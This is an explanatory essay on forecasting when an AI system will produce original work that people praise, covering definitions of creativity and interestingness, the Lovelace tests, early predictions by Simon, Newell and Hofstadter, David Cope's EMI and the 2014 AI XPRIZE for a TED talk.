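# Forecasting when AI will produce an original intellectual work that people praise

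## What is being forecast, and why "genuinely interesting" is hard to define

Since the 1950s, computer scientists, philosophers and professional forecasters have tried to predict when a machine will produce an original intellectual work that people admire on its merits. Some have predicted a theorem, others a piece of music, a novel or a blog post. Forecasters use the word "milestone" for a stated achievement whose date they are trying to estimate.

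A good milestone to begin with is an artificial intelligence (AI) system giving a talk that an informed audience praises for its ideas. In 2014, the TED conferences and XPrize, an organiser of technology competitions, announced a prize for something close to this. Earlier XPrize competitions had winning conditions that anyone could check. *Solve for Standing Ovation*, a sceptical Popular Science article about the prize, mentions crossing a finish line first and reaching suborbital altitude twice in two weeks. Much of the difficulty in forecasting the milestone arises because no instrument can settle whether a talk had interesting ideas in the way an altimeter can settle whether a craft flew high enough.

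### Four requirements

Such a talk has to meet four requirements, and it can meet any three without meeting the fourth. Its ideas must be new, and they must be good. The AI system must have produced them without substantial human help. And the audience must receive them as new and good. Polite clapping, or delight at seeing a robot on a stage, would not show that.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) gives an example of good work that is not new. A beginning student works out for herself that free will is compatible with causal determinism, the view that earlier causes fix every event. The idea is respectable, and a teacher might well admire it, but philosophers have been defending it for millennia.

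Work can be new and applauded without being good. In 2010, Randy Powell gave a talk at a TEDx event, one of the independent events that TED licenses, on "vortex-based mathematics", a supposedly undiscovered branch of mathematics that would create free energy and end all diseases. The audience gave him a standing ovation. Two years later, as the magazine The Drift recounts, science bloggers came across the video and dismissed the talk as meaningless jargon. If an AI had written the talk on its own, it would have met every requirement except quality.

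People can also supply all the ideas in a work credited to AI. Noah Goodman, a cognitive scientist at Stanford, told Popular Science how a team could cheat if it knew the 100 possible topics of a contest in advance. It could hire artists and intellectuals to script a talk on each topic, then have the machine play back the right one. The audience might sincerely applaud fresh and excellent ideas, none of which came from the machine.

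An original work can also go unpraised because of how people receive it. For example, an AI system might write an essay containing a sound new argument and post it, labelled as AI-written, on a forum whose regulars close any page they suspect a machine wrote. The argument would get no praise because nobody would read it.

Each requirement needs a different kind of evidence. Novelty can be checked by searching earlier literature. Records of how the work was made are evidence of its provenance, meaning who or what made it and how much each contributed. Someone has to judge quality. Reception is the easiest to observe, but Powell's ovation shows that it can be weak evidence of quality.

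### Novelty plus value

Psychologists' standard definition of creativity also requires a product to be both new and good, or in their terms "novel" and "valuable". Some of them write "useful", "effective" or "appropriate to the task" instead of "valuable". The reason for the requirement of value goes back at least to Immanuel Kant, who remarked that there can be "original nonsense". For example, a random string of letters may never have existed before, but nobody would call it creative.

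In *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, Kim and Runco describe how widely researchers accept the definition and how hard they have found it to turn into a score. If the random string gets 10 out of 10 for originality and 0 for value, a plain average gives it 5, the same as a work with middling marks on both. A geometric mean, which with equal weights is the square root of the product of the two marks, gives it 0, as Kant's remark would suggest. Kim and Runco propose a weighted geometric mean, but somebody still has to choose the weights and supply the marks.

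Philosophers disagree about whether something must be valuable to be creative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from Alison Hills and Alexander Bird of an elaborate new torture device that kills its victims too quickly to be useful even for torture. Hills and Bird hold that the device may still be creative. Berys Gaut prefers a weaker value condition, under which a creative thing needs only to be good of its kind. But a talk can be excellent of its kind, with perfect timing and a moving anecdote, and contain no idea worth having. Since the milestone concerns the ideas, a forecaster has to specify that "good" applies to them.

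We also have to decide who the work must be new to. The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes psychological creativity, where the idea is new to the person who has it, from historical creativity, where nobody has had it before. Calculus was new to Newton whether or not Leibniz had invented it first. A historically new idea is always new to the person who has it, but the reverse is often not true, as with the student's theory of free will.

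A listener at a conference wants something close to historical novelty, or at least novelty to the people in the room. Psychological novelty is also hard to establish for a large language model. This is the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and it is trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. Historians can ask what Newton had read, but a model's training text may include an obscure statement of almost any idea, and failing to find that statement does not prove it isn't there.

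Boden adds surprise to novelty and value, and she sorts creative processes into three kinds. Combination joins old ideas in a new way, as when Niels Bohr compared the atom to the solar system. Exploration produces something new within existing rules, as when Dickens piled up adjectives to describe Scrooge without breaking the rules of English grammar. Transformation changes the rules themselves, as when Lobachevsky and other mathematicians dropped one of Euclid's axioms and obtained new geometries. Two forecasters can agree that a talk must be "original" and still give dates decades apart if one would accept a clever combination and the other requires a transformation.

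Some philosophers would add further requirements, such as that the work be made by an agent, someone who can deserve credit for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that computers already produce things that are valuable and new to the computers themselves. It cites Harold Cohen's painting program Aaron, whose pictures have hung in the Tate, and the Go-playing program AlphaGo, whose moves broke with human convention. It regards agency as perhaps the last obstacle to calling such programs truly creative. The four requirements leave that question open because they concern the work, its provenance and its reception. A person who thinks no machine can be creative could therefore still forecast a date for the talk.

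### Three accounts of "interesting"

A statement can be new and true but still boring, as an exact count of the commas in *Hamlet* might be. So praise for ideas depends on a further quality, usually called being interesting, and there have been several attempts to define it.

In *That's Interesting!*, the sociologist Davis (1971) argued that a theory interests people when it denies something they had taken for granted. He collected social theories that had circulated widely and found that they all claimed that what seems to be X is in reality non-X. Émile Durkheim's readers thought of suicide as the act of an individual, but he argued that it was a process characteristic of a society. Max Weber's readers assumed that a society's economy shaped its religion, but he argued that religion influenced the economy. On Davis's account, people find a theory obvious if it confirms what they assumed,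 irrelevant if it touches none of their assumptions, and absurd if it denies all of them together, as would the claim that social factors have no effect on behaviour.

Davis says that interesting claims deny weakly held beliefs. More precisely, he adds in a footnote that interest grows with the strength of the belief being denied up to a certain point, beyond which the audience concludes that the speaker is mad. An experimenter could test this by first asking an audience how firmly they believe each of twenty statements, then having a speaker deny them and collecting ratings of interest. If Davis is right, the ratings should rise with the firmness of the belief and then fall sharply.

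The account also predicts that audiences will disagree about what is interesting. Davis argues that specialists form a discipline by accepting the denial of some common belief. A claim that surprises them by rejecting that denial will strike outsiders as something everybody already knew. The same talk can therefore interest one audience and bore another, so a forecast needs to specify the audience.

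The account fails because it leaves out truth. Davis openly held that a theory's truth has very little to do with its impact, and that people can go on finding a theory interesting after others have refuted it. A program could take a list of common beliefs, negate each one and attach a confident argument, and judges who applied only Davis's rule would reward the falsehoods that surprised them.

Davis examined only theories that had already succeeded. He had no comparison group of theories that denied a common assumption and were forgotten, so his survey cannot show how often such denials succeed. His own experience also suggests that the recipe has limits. He tried to add a thirteenth category to his list of twelve, could find no convincing example for half of it, and gave up. He observed that the more systematic he made his scheme, the less interesting it became.

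Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, located interest inside the observer. Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, treats learning as compression, that is, finding a way to describe the same observations in fewer bits. Newton's law of gravity is a short formula that saves a great many bits in describing falling apples. Data are beautiful to an observer, in his terms, when the observer can already describe them briefly. They are interesting only while the description is getting shorter. In symbols, beauty is a quantity that changes over time and interest is its first derivative, the rate at which it grows. For an observer who learns in steps, the simplest version is

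interest = C(p, h) − C(p′, h)

Here h is everything the observer has seen so far, p is the observer's compression method before learning, p′ is the method after learning, and C is the length of the resulting description in bits. The difference between the two lengths is meaningful only if both methods compress the same data.

A string of 1,000 binary digits that looks random takes 1,000 bits to store. If the observer then notices that it is the same ten digits repeated a hundred times, a description of about 30 bits is enough. The interest is the number of bits saved, here about 970. On the next reading the description gets no shorter, so the interest is zero. A string of real coin tosses also scores zero, because its description stays at 1,000 bits however long anyone studies it. Schmidhuber's own examples of the extremes are a dark room, which is wholly predictable, and a screen of white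 noise, which is wholly unpredictable. Both are boring because neither leaves anything to learn. A listener choosing a song does best somewhere between one she has just heard ten times and one whose rhythm and tonality are completely strange to her.

This improves on the idea that surprise alone makes things interesting. Schmidhuber's curious programs of 1990 earned a reward whenever their predictions failed, on the assumption that a failure meant there was something to learn. He and his collaborators saw that such a program would concentrate on noise, because its predictions there would keep failing. The 1991 version rewarded improvement in prediction instead.

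Schmidhuber's formula, like Davis's account, depends on the observer. People who have studied the principles of Schönberg's twelve-tone music tend to enjoy it more than people who have not, which Schmidhuber attributes to their being better at finding its regularities. He also proposed an experiment in which subjects would try to predict sequences containing learnable patterns and report how rewarding they found it. If he is right, the reward should peak when their predictions improve fastest and disappear once the predictions are perfect.

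However, compression progress has serious gaps as a rule for judging a talk. Nobody can measure how many bits a listener's memory uses, and no general method exists for finding the shortest description of a given set of data. The formula also leaves out importance. Compressing the repeated digits saves 970 bits, but no audience would applaud it. Compression doesn't guarantee truth either, because a theory can compress everything a listener has observed and fail on what she has not, as Newton's did on the deviations that Einstein later explained. Schmidhuber deliberately excludes pleasures from other sources, such as loving a song because it was playing during a first kiss, and he counts praise itself as an external reward. His theory therefore explains only part of a real ovation, which reflects emotion as well as learning.

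The third account, which is barely a theory, is that a named expert decides. People have settled bets about AI this way, with a named mathematician as judge. This rule makes every forecast testable in a crude sense, because the expert says yes or no on a set date. The expert can also consider truth, importance and taste, which the other two accounts leave out. There may be a reason in principle to keep a human judge. In *Is It Possible to Build Dramatically Compelling Interactive Digital Entertainment*, a paper given at a 2001 conference on computer games, Bringsjord mentions his argument that deciding whether a story is interesting is computationally unsolvable. If so, no program can give the right answer for every story, though one might still do well on most.

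Relying on one expert judge makes a forecast about AI partly a forecast about that person. Two experts of equal standing may disagree, and a judge may believe a surprising falsehood just outside her own field. She may also rate a work higher or lower because a machine made it. Blind evaluation, in which the judge does not know whether a person or an AI made the work, addresses this bias. It is easy to arrange for an essay, but a talk that a machine visibly delivers can be judged blind only if the judge reads a transcript or a human speaker performs the text. A transcript would also reduce the influence of delivery. Goodman told Popular Science that TED talks have a recognisable cadence, and that programmers could get far by building in the jokes and stylistic tricks that earn ovations. But an expert's approval of a transcript would not show whether a live audience would have liked the talk,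 and if Davis is right about specialists and outsiders, the two verdicts will often differ.

### The Lovelace tests

Other researchers have tried to design pass-or-fail tests for originality alone. The tests are named after Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 about the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer. She argued that it could not originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Alan Turing replied in 1950 by asking instead whether a machine could ever surprise us.

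Machines have since surprised people in ways that few would call original thought. In 1994 Karl Sims wanted virtual creatures to learn to walk, so he evolved them in a simulated world, selecting those with the highest average ground speed over ten seconds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some of the winners grew tall and stiff and gained their speed by falling over. The result was surprising but easy to explain once someone had seen it.

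The original Lovelace Test depends on whether the designer of an AI system can explain its output. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci proposed it in 2001, in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, as an alternative to the Turing Test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. They complained that the Turing Test encourages programmers to build tricks. A system passes the Lovelace Test if it produces some output through processes it can repeat, not through a hardware fluke, and the designer cannot explain how it did so. Anyone with the designer's knowledge and resources may stand in for the designer. In his paper on computer games, Bringsjord tightened the last condition by requiring the explanation to appeal to the system's architecture, stored knowledge and core functions. The designer may take months, or even a year or two, to produce the explanation.

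He gives two examples of failure. In the first, an imaginary case, the theorem-proving program OTTER settles a problem that mathematicians have failed to solve for decades, and newspapers call it brilliant. OTTER fails because its user can account for the proof completely from the encoded axioms, the search procedure and the rules of inference. The second is BRUTUS, a story generator that Bringsjord and David Ferrucci spent years building. It could write "Hart's eyes were like big bleeding suns." The striking adjective came from a list of bizarre modifiers that the designers had put into the program because research on readers suggested that bizarre images hold attention. BRUTUS fails because the inventiveness was Ferrucci's, which bears directly on the requirement of no substantial human help. OTTER's failure is harder to accept, because mathematicians would admire the proof, yet it doesn't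 count because somebody understands how the program produced it.

Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, reported an objection to the original Lovelace Test, which a system passes only if its designers cannot explain its output. The objection is that no system could ever pass, because anyone able to build the system could, with enough time, explain its output. If the system learns, they could work out what data must have led to that output. With large language models, the result depends even more on what counts as an explanation. Their developers know the architecture and the training method, and if that is enough, the models fail. If an explanation has to trace how the model arrived at a particular sentence, developers generally cannot give one, so the models pass whether their writing is dull or excellent.

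Riedl's replacement relies on difficult requests instead of explanation. A human evaluator chooses a type of work, such as a story or a painting, and a set of constraints on it. The AI system must produce a work of that type that meets the constraints to the evaluator's satisfaction. A referee who knows the field rejects any request that would be unrealistic for an average person. Riedl's example is a request for a story in which a boy falls in love with a girl, aliens abduct him, and she saves the world with the help of a talking cat. Combining odd constraints makes it unlikely that the system can copy an existing answer.

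The test also yields a score. Each evaluator starts with one constraint, adds another each round, and stops when the system first fails. Riedl averages the numbers of these failed rounds across evaluators, so a system that fails in rounds 4, 6 and 8 with three evaluators scores 6. He describes the score as the mean number of challenges passed, but his formula also counts the failed round, so the true mean here is 5. The slip does not change how systems rank.

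*Lovelace 2.0* is far easier to run than the original, which *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, calls "rather abstract". The survey gives the amount of human labour as the drawback of Riedl's version. A larger problem for forecasting a praised talk is that Riedl excludes aesthetic judgement. The work only has to satisfy the constraints, and it need be no better than an average unskilled person could manage. *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) accordingly treats the updated test as a test of intelligence, in which a machine offers compelling evidence if it handles a judge's constraints no worse than an ordinary person. A present-day chatbot will write the story of the talking cat on request, but nobody will praise the result. Riedl also set no pass mark, so a forecaster using his test would have to add one.

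### Kinds of forecast question

Forecasters have to write whatever standard they adopt into a resolution criterion, the rule that decides whether a forecast came true. "An AI gives a brilliant talk by 2030" has no such rule. "By the end of 2030, at least seven of these ten named specialists rate the ideas in an AI-written talk as new and important" is nearly complete, but it still needs a clause on how much human help is allowed.

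An event question is about whether something will publicly happen, such as whether an AI system will receive a standing ovation for a talk at a TED conference before 2031. Newspaper reports and video will usually be enough to answer it. But the answer may be no because the organisers never invite an AI system, in which case we would learn nothing about what AI systems can do.

A capability question is about whether AI could do something, even if nobody has it do so. This is closer to what most people want to know, but it is harder to resolve, because without a trial there is only opinion. For the same achievement and deadline, the event can't be more probable than the capability, because a machine that has given the talk must have been able to give it. A forecaster who puts the event at 40 percent and the capability at 30 percent has either made a mistake or used a looser standard for the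 event, such as allowing a human scriptwriter.

A conditional question counts only if a stated condition is met. For example, forecasters could be asked, "If a university presents an AI-written talk to 200 specialists in 2029, will most of them rate its ideas as highly as those of the human speakers?" If nobody holds the trial, the forecasts aren't scored. Forecasters therefore don't have to predict whether anyone will hold it, but the question may never be answered.

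Many forecasts are given as dates. A median forecast is the date by which a forecaster thinks there is a 50 percent chance the milestone will have been reached. Someone who gives the talk a 20 percent chance of happening by 2028, 50 percent by 2031 and 80 percent by 2045 has a median of 2031, but that year alone doesn't show how uncertain they are. Someone who thinks the talk will probably never happen has no median date. A forecaster can also consistently hold a median of 2027 for AI being able to give the talk and 2035 for the talk taking place, if she expects conference organisers to be slow.

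## Early predictions: Simon and Newell in 1958, Hofstadter in 1979

On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that computers would soon do original work in mathematics and music. He had prepared the speech with Allen Newell, another founder of AI research, and a journal published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). It contained four predictions, each meant to come true within ten years.

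In 1958, Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition", would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem", and would write music that critics accepted as having "considerable aesthetic value". They also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or, in the full wording that Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote, of qualitative statements about the characteristics of such programs. The theorem and music predictions come closest to the milestone of an admired talk, because both require new work that somebody judges to be good.

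### The evidence in 1957

Simon and Newell based their confidence on a distinction between well-structured and ill-structured problems. A well-structured problem can be stated in numbers and solved by a known procedure, as when a clerk schedules a factory's production. An ill-structured problem has a vague goal or no known procedure. Their example was an executive searching for the words to draft a sick-leave policy. They argued that computers could now begin working on ill-structured problems by using heuristics, which are rules of thumb that narrow a search without guaranteeing an answer.

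Simon and Newell's best evidence was the Logic Theorist, a program they had written with J. C. Shaw to find proofs in formal logic. It worked backwards from the statement it had to prove. To prove B, it could look for an established theorem of the form "A implies B" and then try to prove A. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic, so none of the theorems it proved was new.

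Simon and Newell's example in music was the *Illiac Suite*, a string quartet that Lejaren Hiller and Leonard Isaacson produced with the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois. For the early movements, the program generated notes at random and discarded any that broke the rules of counterpoint, the art of combining melodies. Simon told the banquet audience that a competent judge had found the suite "aesthetically interesting".

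Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), a blog post with long extracts from the speech, includes the rest of the evidence. One program played a fair game of checkers, several played rudimentary chess, and another designed small electric motors to customers' specifications. Simon warned that there were still very few successful examples, but said there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create".

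The programs existed, but each performed an easy version of its task, and nobody had measured how much harder the full version would be. Finding a proof of a textbook theorem shows that a machine can search, but it is little help in estimating how long a search for an important new theorem would take, because the number of possible steps grows very quickly with the length of a proof.

Psychologists and mathematicians heavily criticised the speech. In a *Letter to the Editor* (1958), the mathematician Richard Bellman gave a sarcastic rule for becoming an honoured prophet: "Never make negative predictions."

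### Dating the chess and theorem predictions

IBM's program Deep Blue lost a match to the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, 4–2 in 1996 and beat him 3.5–2.5 in May 1997. That was thirty-nine and a half years after Simon's speech, so the prediction came true almost thirty years late.

Even this date is debatable. A mailing-list post from October 1997, *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, noted that no major chess organisation had recognised the match as a world championship. Lee Daniel Crocker (1997), in *Re: Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, replied that Deep Blue would probably have failed in the qualifying rounds for the title, because its makers had tuned it to beat one man. The escape clause about the rules makes the date even harder to fix. The organisers of the human championship do not admit computers, so on a literal reading the prediction's condition was never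 met and the prediction never applied. Chess programs have since become so much stronger than any human player that only the date is worth disputing.

The theorem prediction could be said to have come true on several dates. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map, but they devised the argument themselves and the machine checked a very large number of cases. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. EQP found the proof itself, which makes 1996 a reasonable date. However, a person had posed the conjecture, so the program didn't fully "discover" the theorem, and few people outside the field would have called it important. A strict judge could have waited until 2026, when AI solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis.

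The music prediction is harder to date than either, mainly because of a program that Douglas Hofstadter had not expected to see.

### Hofstadter's speculations

Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, published *Gödel, Escher, Bach* in 1979, and it won a Pulitzer Prize. In the book, he speculated about a series of questions on AI, including whether any chess program would be able to beat everyone. He answered that only "programs of general intelligence" would, and that such a program might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry.

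The computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* between Kasparov's two matches against Deep Blue, and judged that events had thoroughly disproved this passage. Deep Blue could only generate "a next move of extraordinary quality", and had no way to answer a question such as whether a bishop on a black square would ever reach a white one.

Hofstadter was equally doubtful about music. He expected composing programs to produce no new kinds of beauty "for a long time". He called it grotesque to think that a cheap, mass-produced music box might soon compose pieces that Chopin or Bach could have written had they lived longer. He wrote that a program would have to wander the world and know what it was to be lonely on a chilly night before it could write music as good as theirs.

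Hofstadter gave no dates for his two speculations, so nobody can score them as they can Simon and Newell's predictions. But he did say that a machine would need general intelligence before it could play unbeatable chess, and would need to have lived and felt before it could compose great music. A single machine that did either without the prerequisite would refute that claim, whenever it appeared.

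### EMI

David Cope, a composer at the University of California, Santa Cruz, began work on Experiments in Musical Intelligence, or EMI, in 1981. Cope (1999) writes in *Facing the Music* that he first wanted EMI to compose in his own style, but he knew his music too intimately to define its style for a computer. He turned to classical composers instead. By 1991 EMI had produced pieces in the style of Bach, Mozart, Chopin, Stravinsky and others.

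In *Sounds Like Bach*, Hofstadter describes EMI's method as chopping up a composer's works and reassembling the fragments. Two constraints keep the result coherent. Each voice has to move from note to note much as it does in the originals, and each fragment has to occupy a position in the new piece similar to its position in the old one. He compares this to a jigsaw puzzle, where a piece must fit its neighbours and also make sense in the picture. EMI also looks for "signatures", patterns that recur across a composer's works, and reuses them.

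Hofstadter, who had known Chopin's mazurkas for years, came across an EMI mazurka in the style of Chopin in 1995 and played it several times at the piano. It seemed to him new and expressive, and it shook him. In *The Surprising Prowess of an Automated Music Composer*, he says that he might not have accepted the piece as a lost work by Chopin, but would easily have believed that a graduate student who loved Chopin had written it.

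In October 1997 he presided over a listening test at the University of Oregon. The pianist Winifred Kerner played three pieces in Bach's style: one by Bach, one by EMI, and one by her husband, Steven Larson, who taught music theory there. *Silicon Bach*, a repost of a New York Times article by George Johnson (1997), reported that the audience thought the computer had written Larson's piece and Bach had written EMI's. Larson found it "very disconcerting" that a program could fool people this way.

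The result is weak evidence about EMI's quality. There are six ways to match three composers to three pieces, so an audience guessing at random would have reached this verdict one time in six. Larson's piece may also have been a poor imitation. And the listeners were asked who had written each piece, not how good it was.

Hofstadter's lectures provide more evidence, because he repeated a similar exercise with many audiences. When he played short pieces by Bach and EMI, usually about two thirds of the listeners identified the real Bach. At the Eastman School of Music, he played one mazurka by Chopin and one by EMI, and nearly all the composition and theory faculty took EMI's for the real one. They should be good judges of Chopin, so their mistake is harder to dismiss than the Oregon audience's, although it involved only two short pieces.

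After the Oregon test, Hofstadter told Johnson that he was baffled and troubled. He took some comfort that EMI had no style of its own and had to copy composers who did. He also thought that its music stopped making sense after twenty or thirty seconds, like random lines from a Keats sonnet. Cope conceded that real Bach was better and that EMI's music was beautiful but perhaps not profound. In *Sounds Like Bach*, Hofstadter wrote that he feared Chopin, music as a whole, or the human mind was much shallower than he had thought.

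EMI did not refute everything Hofstadter had written in 1979. It worked within styles that people had invented, so it produced no new kind of beauty. It also took one composer years to build, unlike a mass-produced music box. But it wrote short pieces that moved people who had spent decades with the originals, even though it had no experience of life. Hofstadter could reply that the scores EMI drew on reflected the life experience of composers such as Chopin. He would then be conceding the practical point that a machine can use what people have put into their work without living through any of it.

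The date when Simon and Newell's music prediction was met depends on who counts as a critic. If one competent judge is enough, the *Illiac Suite* had nearly met the standard before Simon gave the speech. If expert listeners count, the date could be the 1990s, when EMI impressed Hofstadter and the Eastman faculty. Professional critics were much less impressed. Jim Aiken, whom Cope quotes, thought EMI's Mozart recognisable but "bad Mozart". A critic at the music site Slipped Disc heard ten samples from Emily Howell, a later program of Cope's, and found them "aesthetically null and void". By all of these standards except the first, the prediction missed its ten-year deadline.

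### Hofstadter in 2023

Hofstadter kept his doubts about AI long after EMI. The forum post *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* says that he energetically criticised GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early large language models. By June 2023, when he spoke to Amy Jo Kim for the podcast episode *Doug Hofstadter*, he had largely given up those doubts. He said he had once expected that nothing would come even remotely close to a human mind for hundreds of years. But programs had since beaten the best players at chess and Go, and had then learned to translate, answer difficult questions and write poetry. He described his core beliefs as "collapsing". Asked how soon AI might eclipse humanity, he said that part of him thought five years, part thought twenty, and part had no idea.

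He also gave up his belief that deep thinking could not come from a network in which signals travel in only one direction, which is how he described the networks behind large language models. He now suspected that the human mind was less complex than he had imagined when he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

Hofstadter still thought in 2023 that experience matters. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023) quotes him calling it "a deep mistake" to treat systems with no experience outside text as perfectly reliable authorities. This claim is more modest than his 1979 one, because it concerns how far people should trust a machine's statements and leaves open how good its music or essays could be.

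### Kurzweil's prediction for 2009

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made many dated predictions in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. One, as quoted by the forum commenter blakestacey, was that "interactive brain-generated music" would be "another popular genre" in 2009. This prediction was wrong. People had made music from brain signals in concerts and laboratories long before 2009, but it did not become a genre that ordinary listeners would recognise.

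A defender could still say that the music existed and that Kurzweil never said how popular it had to be. Many disagreements like this can lead to very different totals. Kurzweil counted 102 of his 108 predictions for 2009 as correct, but the volunteers whose ratings appear in *Assessing Kurzweil* judged fewer than half of those they checked to be more right than wrong. One commenter there suggested that charitable readers would call a vague prediction basically true and less charitable readers would call it false.

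Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did worse. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that an organiser divided them into 105 statements and 34 volunteers returned assessments. *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) reports that more than half were rated strongly wrong.

### What went wrong

Simon and Newell correctly predicted what machines would eventually do, but they expected it too soon. Chess took about four times as long as they had allowed, and so did the theorem if EQP's proof counts. If only the theorems of 2026 count, it took about seven times as long. Multiplying all their deadlines by four would have produced fairly good forecasts. Hofstadter expected progress to be slower than it was, if he remembered his earlier expectations correctly in 2023. The early record therefore does not show that people always expect AI too soon.

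Hofstadter's main error was to assume that unbeatable chess requires general intelligence. Such an assumption limits a forecaster's probabilities even when no dates are given, because it means that unbeatable chess can't be more likely than general intelligence by any given year. A forecaster in 1979 who accepted it and gave general intelligence a 2 percent chance by 1997 had to give Deep Blue's victory 2 percent or less. Without the assumption, the same forecaster could have chosen a much higher number based on the steady improvement of chess programs. People who now say that an AI must be conscious before it can have an idea worth applauding are making the same kind of assumption.

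Simon and Newell may have made the opposite mistake. They gave chess, mathematics and music the same deadline, apparently assuming that progress in heuristic problem solving would advance all three together. Deep Blue won largely through fast, specialised search, which was of no use for composing music.

The forecasts were also hard to score because they used the terms "important", "considerable aesthetic value" and "popular" without naming who would judge them. Even if Simon and Newell had been exactly right about the technology, people could still have disputed in 1967 whether a computer-written quartet had satisfied the critics.

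### The goalpost objection

Many people who work on AI would instead blame critics for changing the standard. They say that whenever a machine does something that was supposed to require creativity or intelligence, critics decide that the task never required either.

Cope had good reason to think so. A record company told him that EMI's music was classical, not contemporary, because of its style. Classical companies then told him it was too recent to be classical. A group of computer-music composers decided it wasn't computer music either, because it didn't sound like computer music. In 1989 a local reviewer panned an EMI concert two weeks before it took place, without having heard any of EMI's music. Cope also told Johnson that people moved by an EMI piece would no longer admit they had been moved once they learned that a machine had composed it.

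His best example concerns performance. *Computers Compose Music, But Do We Listen?* (Smoliar, 1994) argued that audiences listen to performances, and that a good performance can matter more than where the piece came from. This suggested that the musicians deserved the credit for EMI's success. Cope had released a recording on a mechanically controlled piano, with no human interpretation, to show exactly what the program had composed. Jason Vantomme complained that the lack of human expression made the music hard to judge. Cope concluded that EMI could not succeed with or without human performers.

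But Smoliar and Vantomme are different people, and each could hold his view consistently. The same is true of the record companies. Critics with different fixed standards will look like one critic who keeps changing the standard to someone trying to satisfy them all. To show that a person's standard has changed, we need to know what it was before and after the result. We have that evidence for Cope's listeners who withdrew their praise, whereas the reviewer who wrote before the concert had no standard that EMI could have met. The critic at Slipped Disc did listen to the samples, but wrote of feeling immense relief at finding them bad, and so was hardly neutral to begin with.

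Some changes of mind are also reasonable. In a 1958 paper on chess programs, Newell, Shaw and Simon treated efforts to program the game as an indication of progress towards "complex and intelligent mechanisms". Deep Blue showed that a machine could win without much of the intelligence that people had expected good chess to require. People who then stopped using chess as a measure of intelligence had learned something, and they would be cheating only if they also denied that the prediction about chess had come true.

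Ernest Davis kept these two questions apart in his review. He marked Hofstadter's speculation as wrong, but argued that Hofstadter was right about a deeper point, that it is important to be able to step outside a task and think about it. Davis thought Kasparov had won in 1996 by doing this, and added that the point would stand even if a later program won, as one soon did. Understood this way, the deeper claim no longer predicts chess results, so they can't refute it.

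Forecasters also change the terms of their predictions afterwards, usually in their own favour. In 1998 the computer scientist William Rapaport asked Simon for the source of the chess prediction. In their exchange, Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that he would make them again (Rapaport and Simon, 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*). All four had a ten-year deadline, but the chess prediction had come true only in 1997.

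## The 2014 prize for an AI that gives a TED talk

Simon and Newell predicted that critics would accept a computer's music, but they never specified which critics. At TED's conference in Vancouver in March 2014, Chris Anderson, the curator of the TED conferences, and Peter Diamandis, the chief executive of XPRIZE, announced a prize that an audience would judge. The A.I. XPRIZE presented by TED would go to the first AI to give a talk so compelling that the audience gave it a standing ovation. In a press release, XPRIZE (2014) specified that the AI must have "no human involvement" and predicted that the competition would result in "the First Humanless TED Talk".

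### The sample rules

XPRIZE had not yet written the final rules. It published one possible format and asked the public how to improve it. Its questions included whether the AI should be a robot or a disembodied voice, and whether to award a prize every year or only to the first team to succeed.

In the sample format, according to Gizmodo's *Will An Artificial Intelligence Ever Deliver A TED Talk?*, judges would draw up a list of 100 possible subjects, which the teams would receive in advance. At the conference, the audience would choose one subject, or the organisers would pick one at random. The AI would then have 30 minutes to prepare a three-minute talk. New Atlas' *Latest XPrize challenges teams to deliver a TED Talk using artificial intelligence* adds that the AI would have to compose and deliver the talk without human assistance.

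The audience would vote by applauding and, "if appropriate", by standing. The AI would then answer two questions from Anderson, and a panel of experts would "add their votes". The sample rules did not include a way to combine the experts' votes with the applause, so it was unclear whether the AI would win if the audience stood but the panel was unimpressed.

XPRIZE also set no prize amount and, as International Business Times (2014) reported, no time frame. Diamandis told New Scientist (*Will robots doing TED talks spark an AI breakthrough?*, 2014) that working out the details would take "some number of months". He said Ray Kurzweil and the computer scientist Sebastian Thrun would advise.

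The ban on human help was the hardest rule to enforce, because a team could use Noah Goodman's trick of hiring people to script every subject in advance. At about 150 words a minute, 100 three-minute talks would total 45,000 words, which is shorter than most novels. A few professional writers could finish that in a few months, and the 30-minute limit would then have no effect. Goodman suggested giving the system a random topic on the spot and letting it gather material from the internet. He told Popular Science that no system could do this in 2014, but that he could imagine one doing it in five years.

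### The arguments for and against the prize

Popular Science asked what a machine-delivered TED talk had to do with advancing AI, and called the contest closer to a "carnival act" than a serious competition. It mocked the scoring by asking whether the organisers would time how quickly each audience stood up if two robots received standing ovations at the same conference. It also compared the contest to crowning Miss America and then quizzing her on geopolitics, objecting that the questions came too late, after the audience had given or withheld its ovation.

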